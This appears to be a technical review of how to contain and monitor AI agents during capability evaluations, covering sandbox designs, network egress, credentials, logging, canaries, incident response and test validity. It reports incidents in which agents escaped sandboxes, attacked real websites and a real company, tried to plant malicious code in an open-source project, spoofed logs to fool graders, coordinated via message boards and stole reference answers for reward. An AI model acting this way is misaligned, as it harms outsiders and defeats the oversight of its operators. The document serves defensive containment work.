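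A virtual machine isolates the agent further by giving it a real kernel of its own. Software called a hypervisor imitates a computer's hardware, and a complete operating system runs on the imitated hardware. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine, and would still need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. Small virtual machines, called microVMs, leave out most of the imitated hardware so that they start faster and contain less code to attack.

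Operators can also combine containers and virtual machines. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* describes a setup in which the agent can create containers, but only inside a small virtual machine. The agent's commands go to a separate copy of the container software inside that machine, so the agent cannot see or control the host's containers.

Full virtual machines imitate a more complete computer than small virtual machines do, and can run systems that small ones cannot. AISI's toolkit has three sandbox types and offers full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Full virtual machines cost more to run, and the code that imitates each extra device may have a flaw that lets an agent reach the host.

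If an agent has a physical computer to itself, it cannot exploit a flaw in the hypervisor to reach other users' programs or data on the same machine. Straiker, a security company, sells a system in which each dedicated machine runs one evaluation at a time and holds no keys for creating new credentials. The agent can still reach anything the machine is connected to, so dedicated hardware does not replace network controls. In its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, the UK government asks how to keep systems of different trust levels very strongly separated without slowing AI down. This suggests that the government does not consider existing products sufficient.

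### Five sandbox products compared

Rashidi points out that researchers rarely test isolation designs against one another. One exception is a May 2026 preprint by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who installed five products on the same kind of Linux server with default settings and compared them on six measures.

They checked whether code in the sandbox could reach 14 system features that past attacks had used, and ran 28 checks for host details that leaked into the sandbox. They also looked at which of seven standard hardening layers, such as a system-call filter, an operator could add without rewriting the product. The other three measures came from public records: published flaws, how quickly products adopted fixes, and whether developers ran continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to expose bugs.

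| Product | Type | Risky features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (28 checks) | Hardening layers the operator cannot add | Published escape-type flaws in 24 months | Public fuzzing | Engine version, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Continuous | Current |
| e2b | Small virtual machine | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | None | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
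| microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | Current |
| arrakis | Small virtual machine | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fuzzing code exists but does not run routinely | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Narrow | Current |

Code inside Daytona's container, which shares the host's kernel, could read the host's exact kernel version and disk serial numbers, while two of the three small virtual machines leaked nothing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov say that the three types separate cleanly on every architectural measure, but their count of reachable features does not fit that claim, since arrakis scored worse than the container. They caution that a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable. In a virtual machine, the features counted may also belong to the agent's own kernel rather than the host's.

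A zero in the column for published flaws can also be misleading. Nobody has published a flaw of any kind in microsandbox's engine, but nobody publicly fuzzes it, so there is little evidence about how many flaws it has. gVisor's zero is more reassuring because its developers search for flaws continuously and have found and fixed flaws of other kinds.

The widest differences were in patching. Engine developers usually released a fix on the day they disclosed the flaw, but products took from no time to more than a year to adopt newer versions. By May 2026, arrakis had missed 12 releases of its engine, including fixes for two serious flaws. An operator that chooses a strong engine but doesn't update it may be less safe than one that keeps a weaker engine up to date.

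The study does not rank the products overall. Only gVisor met the study's escape-resistance standard without caveats, and none of the small virtual machines had continuous public fuzzing. The study did not attempt live escapes, and it covers only operators running code on their own machines. It also leaves out network controls, a large omission for evaluations because the agents at OpenAI, Irregular and the British institute reached outside systems over the network.

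### Closing the network

An environment with no route to the outside gives the strongest network isolation. Inspect's automatically generated settings for Docker, a widely used container system, provide this. However, if an operator supplies its own settings file, that file completely replaces the generated one, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. An operator that writes a file only to change a memory limit can therefore open internet access by leaving out the network setting. To prevent this, AISI tells operators to repeat the no-network setting in their own files. If several machines need to communicate, an internal network can connect them without giving them access to the outside.

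When a test needs an outside service, the safest approach is default-deny egress, in which a firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an allowlist. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any access the agent requires.

An allowlist stops an agent from reaching sites that aren't on the list, but the agent can still misuse the permitted ones. PyPI, the Python package library where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, accepts uploads as well as serving downloads. Because every request passes through a gateway, the gateway can allow reading and block posting. However, an agent can still put information in the address of a page it requests, so the owner of a permitted site might receive that information.

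A gateway also has to be the only route out of the sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AISI asked the agent to find out as much as it could about its sandbox, and tightened the sandbox after each round. When staff added a proxy, a go-between server, to hide AISI's identity, it failed because the network still allowed direct connections. The agent bypassed the proxy and connected to outside services whose security certificates contained AISI's name.

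Operators can easily overlook name lookup, whose requests can carry information out of an environment even when its firewall blocks every ordinary connection. Before a program connects to a website, it sends the site's name to a name server to get the numeric address. If the local server does not have the address, it forwards the request, eventually to a server that the owner of the name controls. A sealed environment needs a name server that lists only the machines inside and forwards nothing. Its settings should also be anonymous. In the OpenClaw experiment, the agent inferred an employee's full name from a username in the name-lookup settings.

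### Supplying software packages

Agents that write code need software packages, and most packages come from public libraries on the internet. OpenAI used a package proxy, an internal store that could fetch packages from the internet. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* argues that this was a mistake, because a package proxy is a network service and can have vulnerabilities. An agent that takes control of the proxy can use its internet connection.

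OpenHands recommends a local mirror containing only the packages that the agent needs, with no outside connections or name lookups. OpenHands develops software for agents and so has a commercial interest, but its reasoning is sound. It suggests Artifactory, the same product that failed at OpenAI, as one way to build the mirror. The important difference from OpenAI's setup is that this mirror has no route to the outside, since staff can fill it in advance and disconnect it before the test begins. An agent that breaks into the mirror gains a second machine but can't use it to reach outside networks.

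The drawback is that somebody has to predict which packages the agent will need. If one is missing, the agent may fail a task it could otherwise have done, or look for another way to get the package. The operator can reduce this risk by running the intended solution first to check that every package is there.

### Credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent can access only the information, systems and tools its task requires. For an evaluation, this should mean that no password or access key inside the sandbox works anywhere else.

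The agent can still use a service without holding the real key. In the OpenClaw experiment, AISI gave the agent dummy keys and put an internal proxy between the agent and the language models it used. Cambridge's setup similarly stores the login token for Claude on the host, outside the sandbox. Withholding the real key prevents the agent from copying it, but the agent can still ask the proxy for anything the key allows. One request in the AISI experiment returned the names of more than a thousand models, from which the agent reconstructed the institute's research history. The real key therefore also needs narrow permissions.

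NIST, NSA and CISA single out channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model without monitoring. For example, an agent that obtained a working key to a model service might be able to start another agent that nobody was recording.

Removing secrets from the sandbox does not stop an agent from finding secrets elsewhere. OpenAI's agents found credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, and only network isolation could have kept the agents from reaching them.

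### Fictional companies with real names

A hacking test usually needs a fictional organisation for the agent to attack. If that organisation's website has an ordinary domain name, such as one ending in .com, a real organisation may already own the name or register it later. One of the Irregular incidents began this way.

Internet standards bodies have reserved certain domain endings, including .test, .example and .invalid, so that nobody can register a public website under them. If a request for a .test name leaks out of the environment, the public name servers have no real site to return. The standards bodies have also reserved three small blocks of numeric addresses for documentation. Engineers often use private addresses instead, which the public internet does not carry either. But the operator's own offices may use the same private addresses, so leaked traffic could reach a colleague's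 computer.

A reserved domain name, such as one ending in .test, ensures only that the fictional company's web address does not belong to a real company. An agent with internet access could still search for the fictional company's name and find a real business, so the operator should also check that no real business uses that name. If a reserved domain would make the exercise too artificial, the operator can register an ordinary one, so that stray requests go to a server under the operator's control.

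### Single-use machines and separate agents

The three American agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning that the operator creates fresh machines for each run and destroys them afterwards. Inspect likewise gives every attempt at a task its own sandbox. Files, stolen passwords or altered programs from one run then cannot help the next agent. The operator has to copy out its records before destroying the machines, or it will lose the evidence of what happened.

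An operator creates a fresh machine by copying a stored image, so any problem in the image carries over to the machine. AISI notes that the contents behind an image's label can change, because publishers release updates under the same label. The operator can specify an exact version instead, but then has to update that version by hand to get security fixes.

Agents running at the same time also need to be separated from each other. The agencies advise operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels, to prevent unauthorised coordination. Separate sandboxes are not enough if the agents can all write to a shared service. For instance, a package mirror that accepts uploads could serve as a message board like the one OpenAI's agents improvised. The mirror should therefore be read-only, or each agent should have its own. Neither measure would have stopped the British institute's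 agents, which left messages for later agents on the public internet.

### More secure than the target

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that an evaluation environment must be more secure than the target being tested. Suppose a test asks an agent to find a flaw in a carefully checked encryption library, and the library runs in a container on an ordinary Linux computer. Breaking out of the container may be easier than finding the flaw. The agent could then read the answer on the host and get a perfect score without studying the library.

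They distinguish inner protections, which are the model's trained constraints on its own behaviour, from outer protections built into the environment. They think current security benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. This is unwise when the test measures how well an agent can find and exploit weaknesses, because the agent can use the same skill to cheat. They call for isolation enforced by hardware, access rights that separate the agent from the answers, and a check that the agent really completed the task.

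The argument explains why a containment standard that is adequate for ordinary software may fail in a hacking test. But it is too weak as a rule for builders, because it ties the environment's strength to the difficulty of the target. If the task is impossible, any way out is easier than the intended solution. Some of the agents at Irregular and the British institute had impossible tasks, or believed they did. The environment has to withstand everything the agent can do in the time available, however hard the target is. Checking beforehand that the task is solvable also gives the agent one less reason to look for a way out.

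Testing is the only practical way to estimate whether an environment is that strong. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest telling agents to cheat and giving them a budget. If the agents have not compromised the environment after spending, say, $10,000, the operator can treat it as effectively secure. They concede that this is no guarantee. A better model might succeed for less, so the operator would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

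Testing containment with an AI agent is dangerous because it encourages the agent to break out. NIST, NSA and CISA advise testing controls with both humans and AI systems before deploying them, but using AI systems only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. In practice, this means putting the environment under test inside another one that the operator already trusts.

### A worked example

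Suppose an operator wants to know whether an agent can steal data from a small company. The test needs a machine for the agent, three simulated targets (a web server, a file server and a database) and a package mirror. All five are small virtual machines running on one physical computer that is used for nothing else.

An internal network joins the five machines and has no connection to the outside. The physical computer has one cable, which leads to a firewall on a separate device. A control server on the other side of the firewall runs the test software and holds the answers and the key to the model. The physical computer can reply to the control server but cannot start a connection.

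The company is fictional, its machines have names ending in .test, and their addresses come from a block reserved for documentation. Each machine has a fixed list of the names it needs, so the environment requires no name server. The target is a random string in the database, and the operator changes the string for every run.

These are the only connections that the design permits:

| From | To | Permitted traffic |
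|---|---|---|
| Control server | Model service | The record of the test so far; the model's next command comes back |
| Control server | Physical computer | Creating and destroying the virtual machines; passing commands to the agent machine and collecting output |
| Agent machine | Web server | Web requests |
| Agent machine | File server | File transfers and logins |
| Agent machine | Package mirror | Downloads only |
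| Web server | Database | Database queries |

The agent cannot contact the database directly. The test measures whether it can find a way through the web server. The table below shows what happens if one layer fails while the others work.

| What fails | What the agent gains | What still contains it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's virtual machine | Control of the physical computer and all five machines, including the string it was meant to steal; the result is worthless | The firewall blocks every connection that the computer tries to start |
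| The internal network, because somebody connects it to the outside cable | Traffic that gets as far as the firewall | The firewall discards it |
| The firewall, because of a wrong rule | Nothing immediately | The internal network still has no connection to the cable |
| The package mirror | Control of one more machine, and perhaps altered packages | The mirror has no outside connection, and no other agent uses it |
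| Credentials, because a live password remains in a stored image | Knowledge of the password | The agent cannot reach the service that accepts it; the operator should still cancel it |
| Target names, because a real company has the same one | Nothing, although the agent may learn of the real company from its training | The agent has no route to the real company |
| Single use, because an old machine survives | An earlier agent's files, which may spoil the result | The isolation and network controls are unchanged |
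| Instructions, because they omit the limits of the task | A reason to think that the mirror or the physical computer is a fair target | All the technical layers |
| The test software on the control server | The answers, the model key and a connection to the model service | The firewall permits no other outside destination |

A single failure is most dangerous at the control server because it needs an outside connection. An agent that took over the server might run the model without supervision. The operator can limit the damage with a key that expires after the test, allows little use and works for no other purpose.

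The firewall has to be a separate device from the computer that runs the virtual machines. If that computer enforced the network rules itself, an agent that broke out of its virtual machine could change them, so one flaw would defeat both barriers. A wrong firewall rule has no visible effect while the virtual machines contain the agent, so the operator might run tests for months without noticing it. An agent that then escaped its virtual machine could reach the internet directly.

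## How can an operator tell that containment is holding, and stop an agent when it is not?

A wrong firewall rule can go unnoticed until something tries to pass through the firewall. An operator therefore has to test the environment before a run, watch it during the run and study the records afterwards. Practices 2 to 7 of the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA cover this work, from preparing staff to restarting after an incident.

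### Testing from the inside

The simplest check is a connectivity test. Before the agent starts, a program on the agent's machine tries to reach a server that the operator owns outside the environment. It tries both the server's name and its IP address, and every attempt should fail. The operator also needs to read the server's log, because a request can reach the server even if no reply comes back.

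A direct test of this kind would probably have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, because the sandboxes had no direct route to the internet and the agents reached it through the package store. The program therefore has to make the same attempts through every service the agent can use. Even then, a failed attempt shows only that one route was closed at one moment. OpenAI records that three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, but that agents got through about 35 hours later.

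Each layer also needs its own test. If an internal network sits behind a firewall, traffic from the agent's machine never reaches the firewall, so a test from that machine cannot reveal a mistake in its rules. Staff have to test the rules from a machine connected directly to the firewall.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which the company now expects outside organisations to run if they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This tests the sandbox against an attacker as capable as the agent it will have to hold. People supervise the test closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside another sandbox.

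The operator should also confirm that every target is simulated and working. A program can look up each target's name from the agent's machine and check that the address belongs to a simulated computer and that the computer answers. At Irregular, Claude attacked a real company after it had trouble reaching the fictional one.

Impossible tasks cause similar trouble. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Those tasks were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some may be very hard rather than impossible, and an evaluation needs hard tasks to measure better models, so removing every unsolved task would go too far. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable in principle.

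### Scope and sign-off

The written scope states which targets the agent may attack, what it may do to them and which networks are off limits. Anthropic advises phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, as it did at Irregular, the agent may doubt whether the systems it sees are real. An instruction still applies even if somebody has left a connection open. Monitors can also judge the agent's actions against the written scope.

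Under practice 2, the operator carries out a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, evaluation or deployment, and goes ahead only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. National Law Review notes that one assessment can cover many runs. A developer that performs a hundred thousand tests could hardly assess each one separately, but environments change after they are assessed. OpenAI warns that security gaps can arise from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. It would make sense to tie the approval to a particular configuration, check that configuration automatically before each run, and ask leadership again when it has changed.

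In the rest of practice 2, the agencies recommend ways to prepare people: agreed criteria for severity, drills, independent auditors, and a channel for affected outsiders to report what they have seen. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises drawing a decision tree in advance, which should record which systems staff can isolate without breaking live services and the consequences of doing nothing. The decision is usually easier for an evaluation than for a commercial system, because no customer depends on the test.

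### Logs the agent cannot alter

During the run, the agencies recommend monitoring four layers. The examples in the last column assume a test that is meant to be sealed.

| Layer | What the log records | What should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's written reasoning and its outputs | A plan to obtain the answers without solving the task |
| Harness | Each command that the software carries out or refuses | Commands aimed at a machine outside the written scope |
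| Host | Programs started, files changed and privileges gained | Administrator powers that the operator did not grant |
| Network | The source, destination and size of each connection | Any connection that the design does not permit |

Specialists disagree about which monitoring record to trust most. In an article in Inc. Russia, the head of one monitoring company calls the model's written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble. Simon Willison, a software blogger, prefers detailed network logs, because a model might suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, while a network log shows what the agent did, regardless of what it wrote.

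The agencies say that agents must not be able to access or interfere with monitors and logs. In practice, each machine should send its logs out of the environment as it produces them, to storage that accepts new entries but does not allow existing ones to be changed. Once an agent controls a machine, the operator can no longer trust what that machine records, so the firewall and the software that runs the virtual machines should keep their own logs. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it, so that monitor needs protection too.

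OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to deceive the automated graders. It says none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders and monitors used. That claim is hard to reconcile with the secondary account that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, unless the two accounts concern different records.

### The missing identity logs

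An identity log records which account or access key made a request and what the service allowed it to do. In TechRadar, the co-founder of Mitiga objects that the agencies left identity and access-token logs out of the layers to monitor. An agent with a stolen but valid key looks like an authorised user, so the network log may show only an ordinary connection to a permitted service. The identity log also shows whose key the agent used and whether it gained new permissions.

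OpenAI's experience supports the objection. Unusual identity-related requests connected with the package store set off the alert on 19 July that led the company to its own agents. OpenAI now includes identity and access records in the basic monitoring it is setting up across its research environments. Saul also puts a catalogue of accounts, keys and tokens first among an operator's preparations.

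The agencies do address identity in their other recommendations, which include limiting each agent's access and revoking credentials it has obtained. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance also refers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. An operator that followed all this advice would probably collect identity logs anyway, but many will use the list of layers as a checklist, so the agencies should add identity to it. A well-sealed sandbox may contain few credentials to log, so identity logs are needed more at the services that support it, such as the package store and the operator's cloud accounts.

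An outside organisation owns its identity logs and may delete them before it knows it needs them. The Mitiga co-founder says 90 days is a typical retention period. Services Australia received notice 84 days after the breach, so with 90-day retention it would have had six days to save the first entries.

### Planted markers

A canary is a planted marker that no legitimate task requires, such as a fake password, a decoy file or an unused server. Anyone who uses it has gone somewhere they should not be, so a canary produces few false alarms. The agencies suggest placing canaries where they will detect agents that have gained access beyond what was intended. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires, along with automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work.

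Canaries are especially useful for revealing a failure that would otherwise have no visible effect. For example, an operator could store a fake password on the physical computer that runs the virtual machines. An agent could find it only by breaking out of its virtual machine, so any attempt to use it would reveal the escape even if the firewall still blocked every route to the internet. The operator could then repair the virtual machine's isolation before the firewall also failed. A canary that has not been triggered is weaker evidence that containment is holding, because an agent may have escaped without touching it.

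### From alert to stop

Most alarms will be false if genuine incidents are rare. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 run in 1,000 would have raised about 141 false alarms over the 141,006 Claude runs that Anthropic reviewed in July. Even if it had also caught all six affected runs, only about 1 alarm in 25 would have been genuine. Staff who see mostly false alarms can easily start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long.

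Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. OpenAI's alert of 27 June shows a different weakness. Responders saw agents using the package store to get into other parts of the network, but let the run continue.

OpenAI now monitors the models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

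A one-hour response would have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where the attack unfolded over more than a day, but too slow for Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, which was online for only about an hour. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk.

Anthropic now uses an automatic classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) likewise recommends automated circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, and graduated measures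 against an AI system actively working against its operators. Stopping an evaluation by mistake usually wastes some computing time and loses a result, which is less serious than letting an outsider be harmed.

The monitor can also fail. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour by the agent. In one simple design, the monitor sends a regular signal during each run. If the signal stops, for example because the monitor has crashed, the run pauses as it would after an alarm.

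Stopping one agent may not be enough, so the agencies recommend pausing similar agents too, which requires the operator to know which agents it is running. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym soon after the alert of 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. Six days later it found another version from the same family still running. It is now developing tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

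A stopped agent may also leave programs, accounts or messages behind. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents installed a program that kept fetching new commands. Shutting down the agents would stop the commands, but someone would still have to remove the program.

### Keeping the evidence

Before deleting a single-use machine, staff should disconnect it where possible and copy its contents. The agencies recommend preserving the model's weights and intermediate versions, the environment and the logs, as far as the investigation needs them. This includes records of actions that the software blocked, which show what the agent attempted even when a control worked. Keeping the weights lets investigators rerun the same model under different conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

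Large investigations need AI to read the records. Inc. Russia reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the agents at Hugging Face, said there was too much data to do the work without it. The agencies advise that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them, since closely related models may miss the same things. Anthropic relied on Claude in its own search for further incidents, and a second check using another developer's model would have been useful.

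Detailed records can contain personal or confidential information. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced internal report IR 8621, published on 2 November, which summarises a workshop held in May with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, participants found that preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may update its log-management guidance. It also plans to revise its main incident-response guidance, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction. It has set no deadlines, so operators have to choose their own retention periods for now.

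### Finding the cause and restarting

Investigators need to find out why the agent looked for a way out as well as how it escaped, because repairing the software flaw would not remove a habit the model learned in training. OpenAI attributes its incident partly to impossible tasks and long working times. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. For example, one agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the program into its answer and received a reward.

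Causes also differ between incidents. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns that treating the cases alike will lead to the wrong remedy. For instance, a stronger virtual machine would not have helped at Irregular, where the internet connection was already open.

OpenAI's restart in July shows the risk of repairing only known flaws. Staff had rebuilt the package store, blocked the vulnerable routes and removed a password that the agents shared, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board. Agents soon reached the internet again through another flaw. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that the earlier activity had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

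Practice 7 sets stricter conditions for a restart. The operator rebuilds from verified copies and confirms that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permission limits and shutdown tools work. It also checks that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded actions. The decision and the remaining risk are then documented. OpenAI is defining who may approve such a restart.

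Replaying a past incident shows only that the controls can stop the same sequence of actions. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built this monitoring knowing what had happened, and the next incident may look different. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, which they did not do in June.

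Incidents during training need extra care because training may already have reinforced the behaviour. The agencies recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce it further nor make it harder to detect later. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks. Anthropic also modified the classifier it now uses in training, to avoid giving models an incentive to evade detection.

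### How much a clean record proves

After a restart, a long series of tests without an incident puts an upper limit on the likely rate of containment failure, but it does not prove that containment is holding. Suppose that each test has the same chance *p* of a containment failure and that the tests are independent. The chance that none of *n* tests has a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000.

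That limit of 3 in 10,000 is about seven times the rate in Anthropic's July review, where six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about 43 in a million. An operator with the July rate would have about a 65% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 runs. It would need about 70,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to 43 in a million. The calculation assumes that monitors catch every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles.

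The assumption of independence is even less realistic, because one wrong setting exposes every run in the same environment. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 runs in each of 100 separately configured environments. For configuration faults, the operator then has 100 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 3 environments in 100. If all the runs took place in one environment, the operator has only one observation and the limit is 95%, so the clean record is almost no evidence about the next environment.

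The known failures were clustered. All six affected Claude runs took place in environments built by one company, and four of those runs attacked the same target. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, so many others could use one agent's way out. A more capable model can also raise the chance of failure in every run at once. The figure of 43 in a million from past tests is therefore a poor forecast for the next set.

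Operators can learn more by counting the environments they have checked and by recording near misses as well as break-ins. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations after its July incidents, it found that models had used several misconfigurations in their sandboxes without compromising anything outside, so a count of outside break-ins alone would have missed these cases.

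## Can a sealed environment still give a true measurement?

A sealed environment protects outsiders, but it can make an agent look less capable than it is. Human attackers search the web, download tools and deceive people. A sealed agent can do these things only to the extent that the operator has simulated them, so it may fail because of something the environment lacked. A success is easier to interpret. An agent that gets through a simulated network by the intended route has at least the ability needed for that network, although a real company might also have staff who notice the attack.

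A model may also behave differently in tests of conduct if it classifies the setting as artificial. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, adds that results vary more as tests move from a single model to systems of several agents.

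### Why the British institute left the internet on

UK AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. The open internet connection matched the conditions of a capable human attacker and let the agents download tools. The institute switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' maximum ability, which is the usual reason for doing so.

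The two reasons for internet access, getting tools and matching a human attacker, justify different amounts of it. A local mirror could have supplied the tools. Matching a human attacker takes much more access, because human attackers research their targets and trick people. But the people on the live internet had not agreed to take part.

The open connection did not clearly improve the measurement either. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), one agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into an unrelated project. The project's name matched a keyword from the range's theme, and the agent wrongly concluded that the code would reach a machine inside the range. This effort showed little about how far the agent could get through the simulated network, but it did show that the agent would deceive real people to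 finish a task. A sealed test could have shown this only with simulated people.

UK AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also giving its cyber ranges the finer network controls that it says it already uses in all its other evaluations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI has also said it will restrict internet access and create more isolated sandboxes.

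### Real systems mistaken for props

A misconfigured test at Irregular let OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hack a real website after the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. OpenAI says the model believed the site was part of the simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

A realistic simulation makes an agent less likely to notice that it is being tested. It also makes the agent less likely to notice when it has reached a real system, because the real and simulated systems look alike. An agent that believes everything around it is simulated can mistake a real login page or customer record for part of the test.

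It is hard to check what an agent believed. UK AISI describes the evidence about its own agents as mixed, and Anthropic has withdrawn its early claims about Claude's beliefs. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that what an agent believed may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, though it would not by itself settle any question of legal intent.

The agent's belief matters less when the network enforces a written scope. UK AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid misusing the internet or deceiving people. It says it was previously unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

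### When a model recognises a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and act differently after release. It expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. One of the main ways to detect this awareness is to read the model's written reasoning, which outside evaluators can do only if the developer chooses to give them access.

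OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports an effect in the opposite direction. OpenAI compared test cases with similar situations in real use, looking at models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a tester is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is about. For example, a model might assume that a barrier is a puzzle the tester wants it to solve.

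OpenAI's account includes no rates or sample sizes, so the size of the effect is unclear. OpenAI does report that models with better test scores tended to behave better in production. A test can therefore help a developer choose between two models even if it gives the wrong rate of misbehaviour for both.

The rate at which a model breaks limits in tests is hard to interpret, because models with the same rate can behave differently in real use. Suppose two models each recognise half of their tests and never mistake real use for a test. The first breaks limits in 2% of cases it thinks are real and 10% of those it recognises as tests. Its measured rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%, three times its real rate. The second breaks limits in 10% of cases it thinks are real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. Its measured rate is also 6%, but it is five times as likely as the first to break limits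 in real use.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, where the newer Claude models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. If they believed this, the measured rate of harmful actions may be higher than the rate in real settings.

OpenAI tries to make some tests more realistic by having the model under test continue real conversations from which identifying details have been removed. If the model uses a tool, a separate language model invents the reply, guided by a snapshot of the original files and a record of earlier tool use. This lets the agent take actions that were not in the original conversation without touching a real system. However, inconsistencies in the invented replies can reveal that the setting is artificial. OpenAI also warns that the next generation of models may easily recognise an environment as artificial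 even if the last generation did not, so the operator has to keep improving it.

### Four ways to supply the outside world

An operator can simulate everything, give the agent a copy of the web, find real organisations willing to be targets, or use the live internet under written rules of engagement, which specify what the agent may contact and what it may do there. The ratings below are rough, and a badly sealed simulation can be riskier than a closely supervised live test.

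| Design | Realism | Risk to outsiders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Good for networks and software; poor for people and the wider web | Low while containment holds | High to build and keep convincing; low for each run |
| Recorded or mirrored web | Good for reading; poor when the agent does something the recording does not cover | Low if the copy has no route to the original | Moderate, because copies go out of date |
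| Real targets that have consented | High for the target itself | Moderate, because the agent may damage the target or reach its neighbours | High for each test, because of contracts, supervision and repairs |
| Live internet under written rules | Highest | High, because an agent can ignore the rules | Low to set up; high to supervise, and higher still after an incident |

A copy of the web contains an agent only if the agent cannot reach the original. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs redirected agents from the website of the research organisation Epoch AI to a local copy, but the agents recognised it as a copy and returned to the live site twice.

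The most realistic way to test a company's defences is to run the agent against its real systems, with its consent. But the company can consent only for itself. If its website runs on a hosting provider's machines, the provider has to agree too. A firewall still has to keep the agent away from everyone else's systems. Staff who expect an attack may also watch more closely than usual, which can distort the result.

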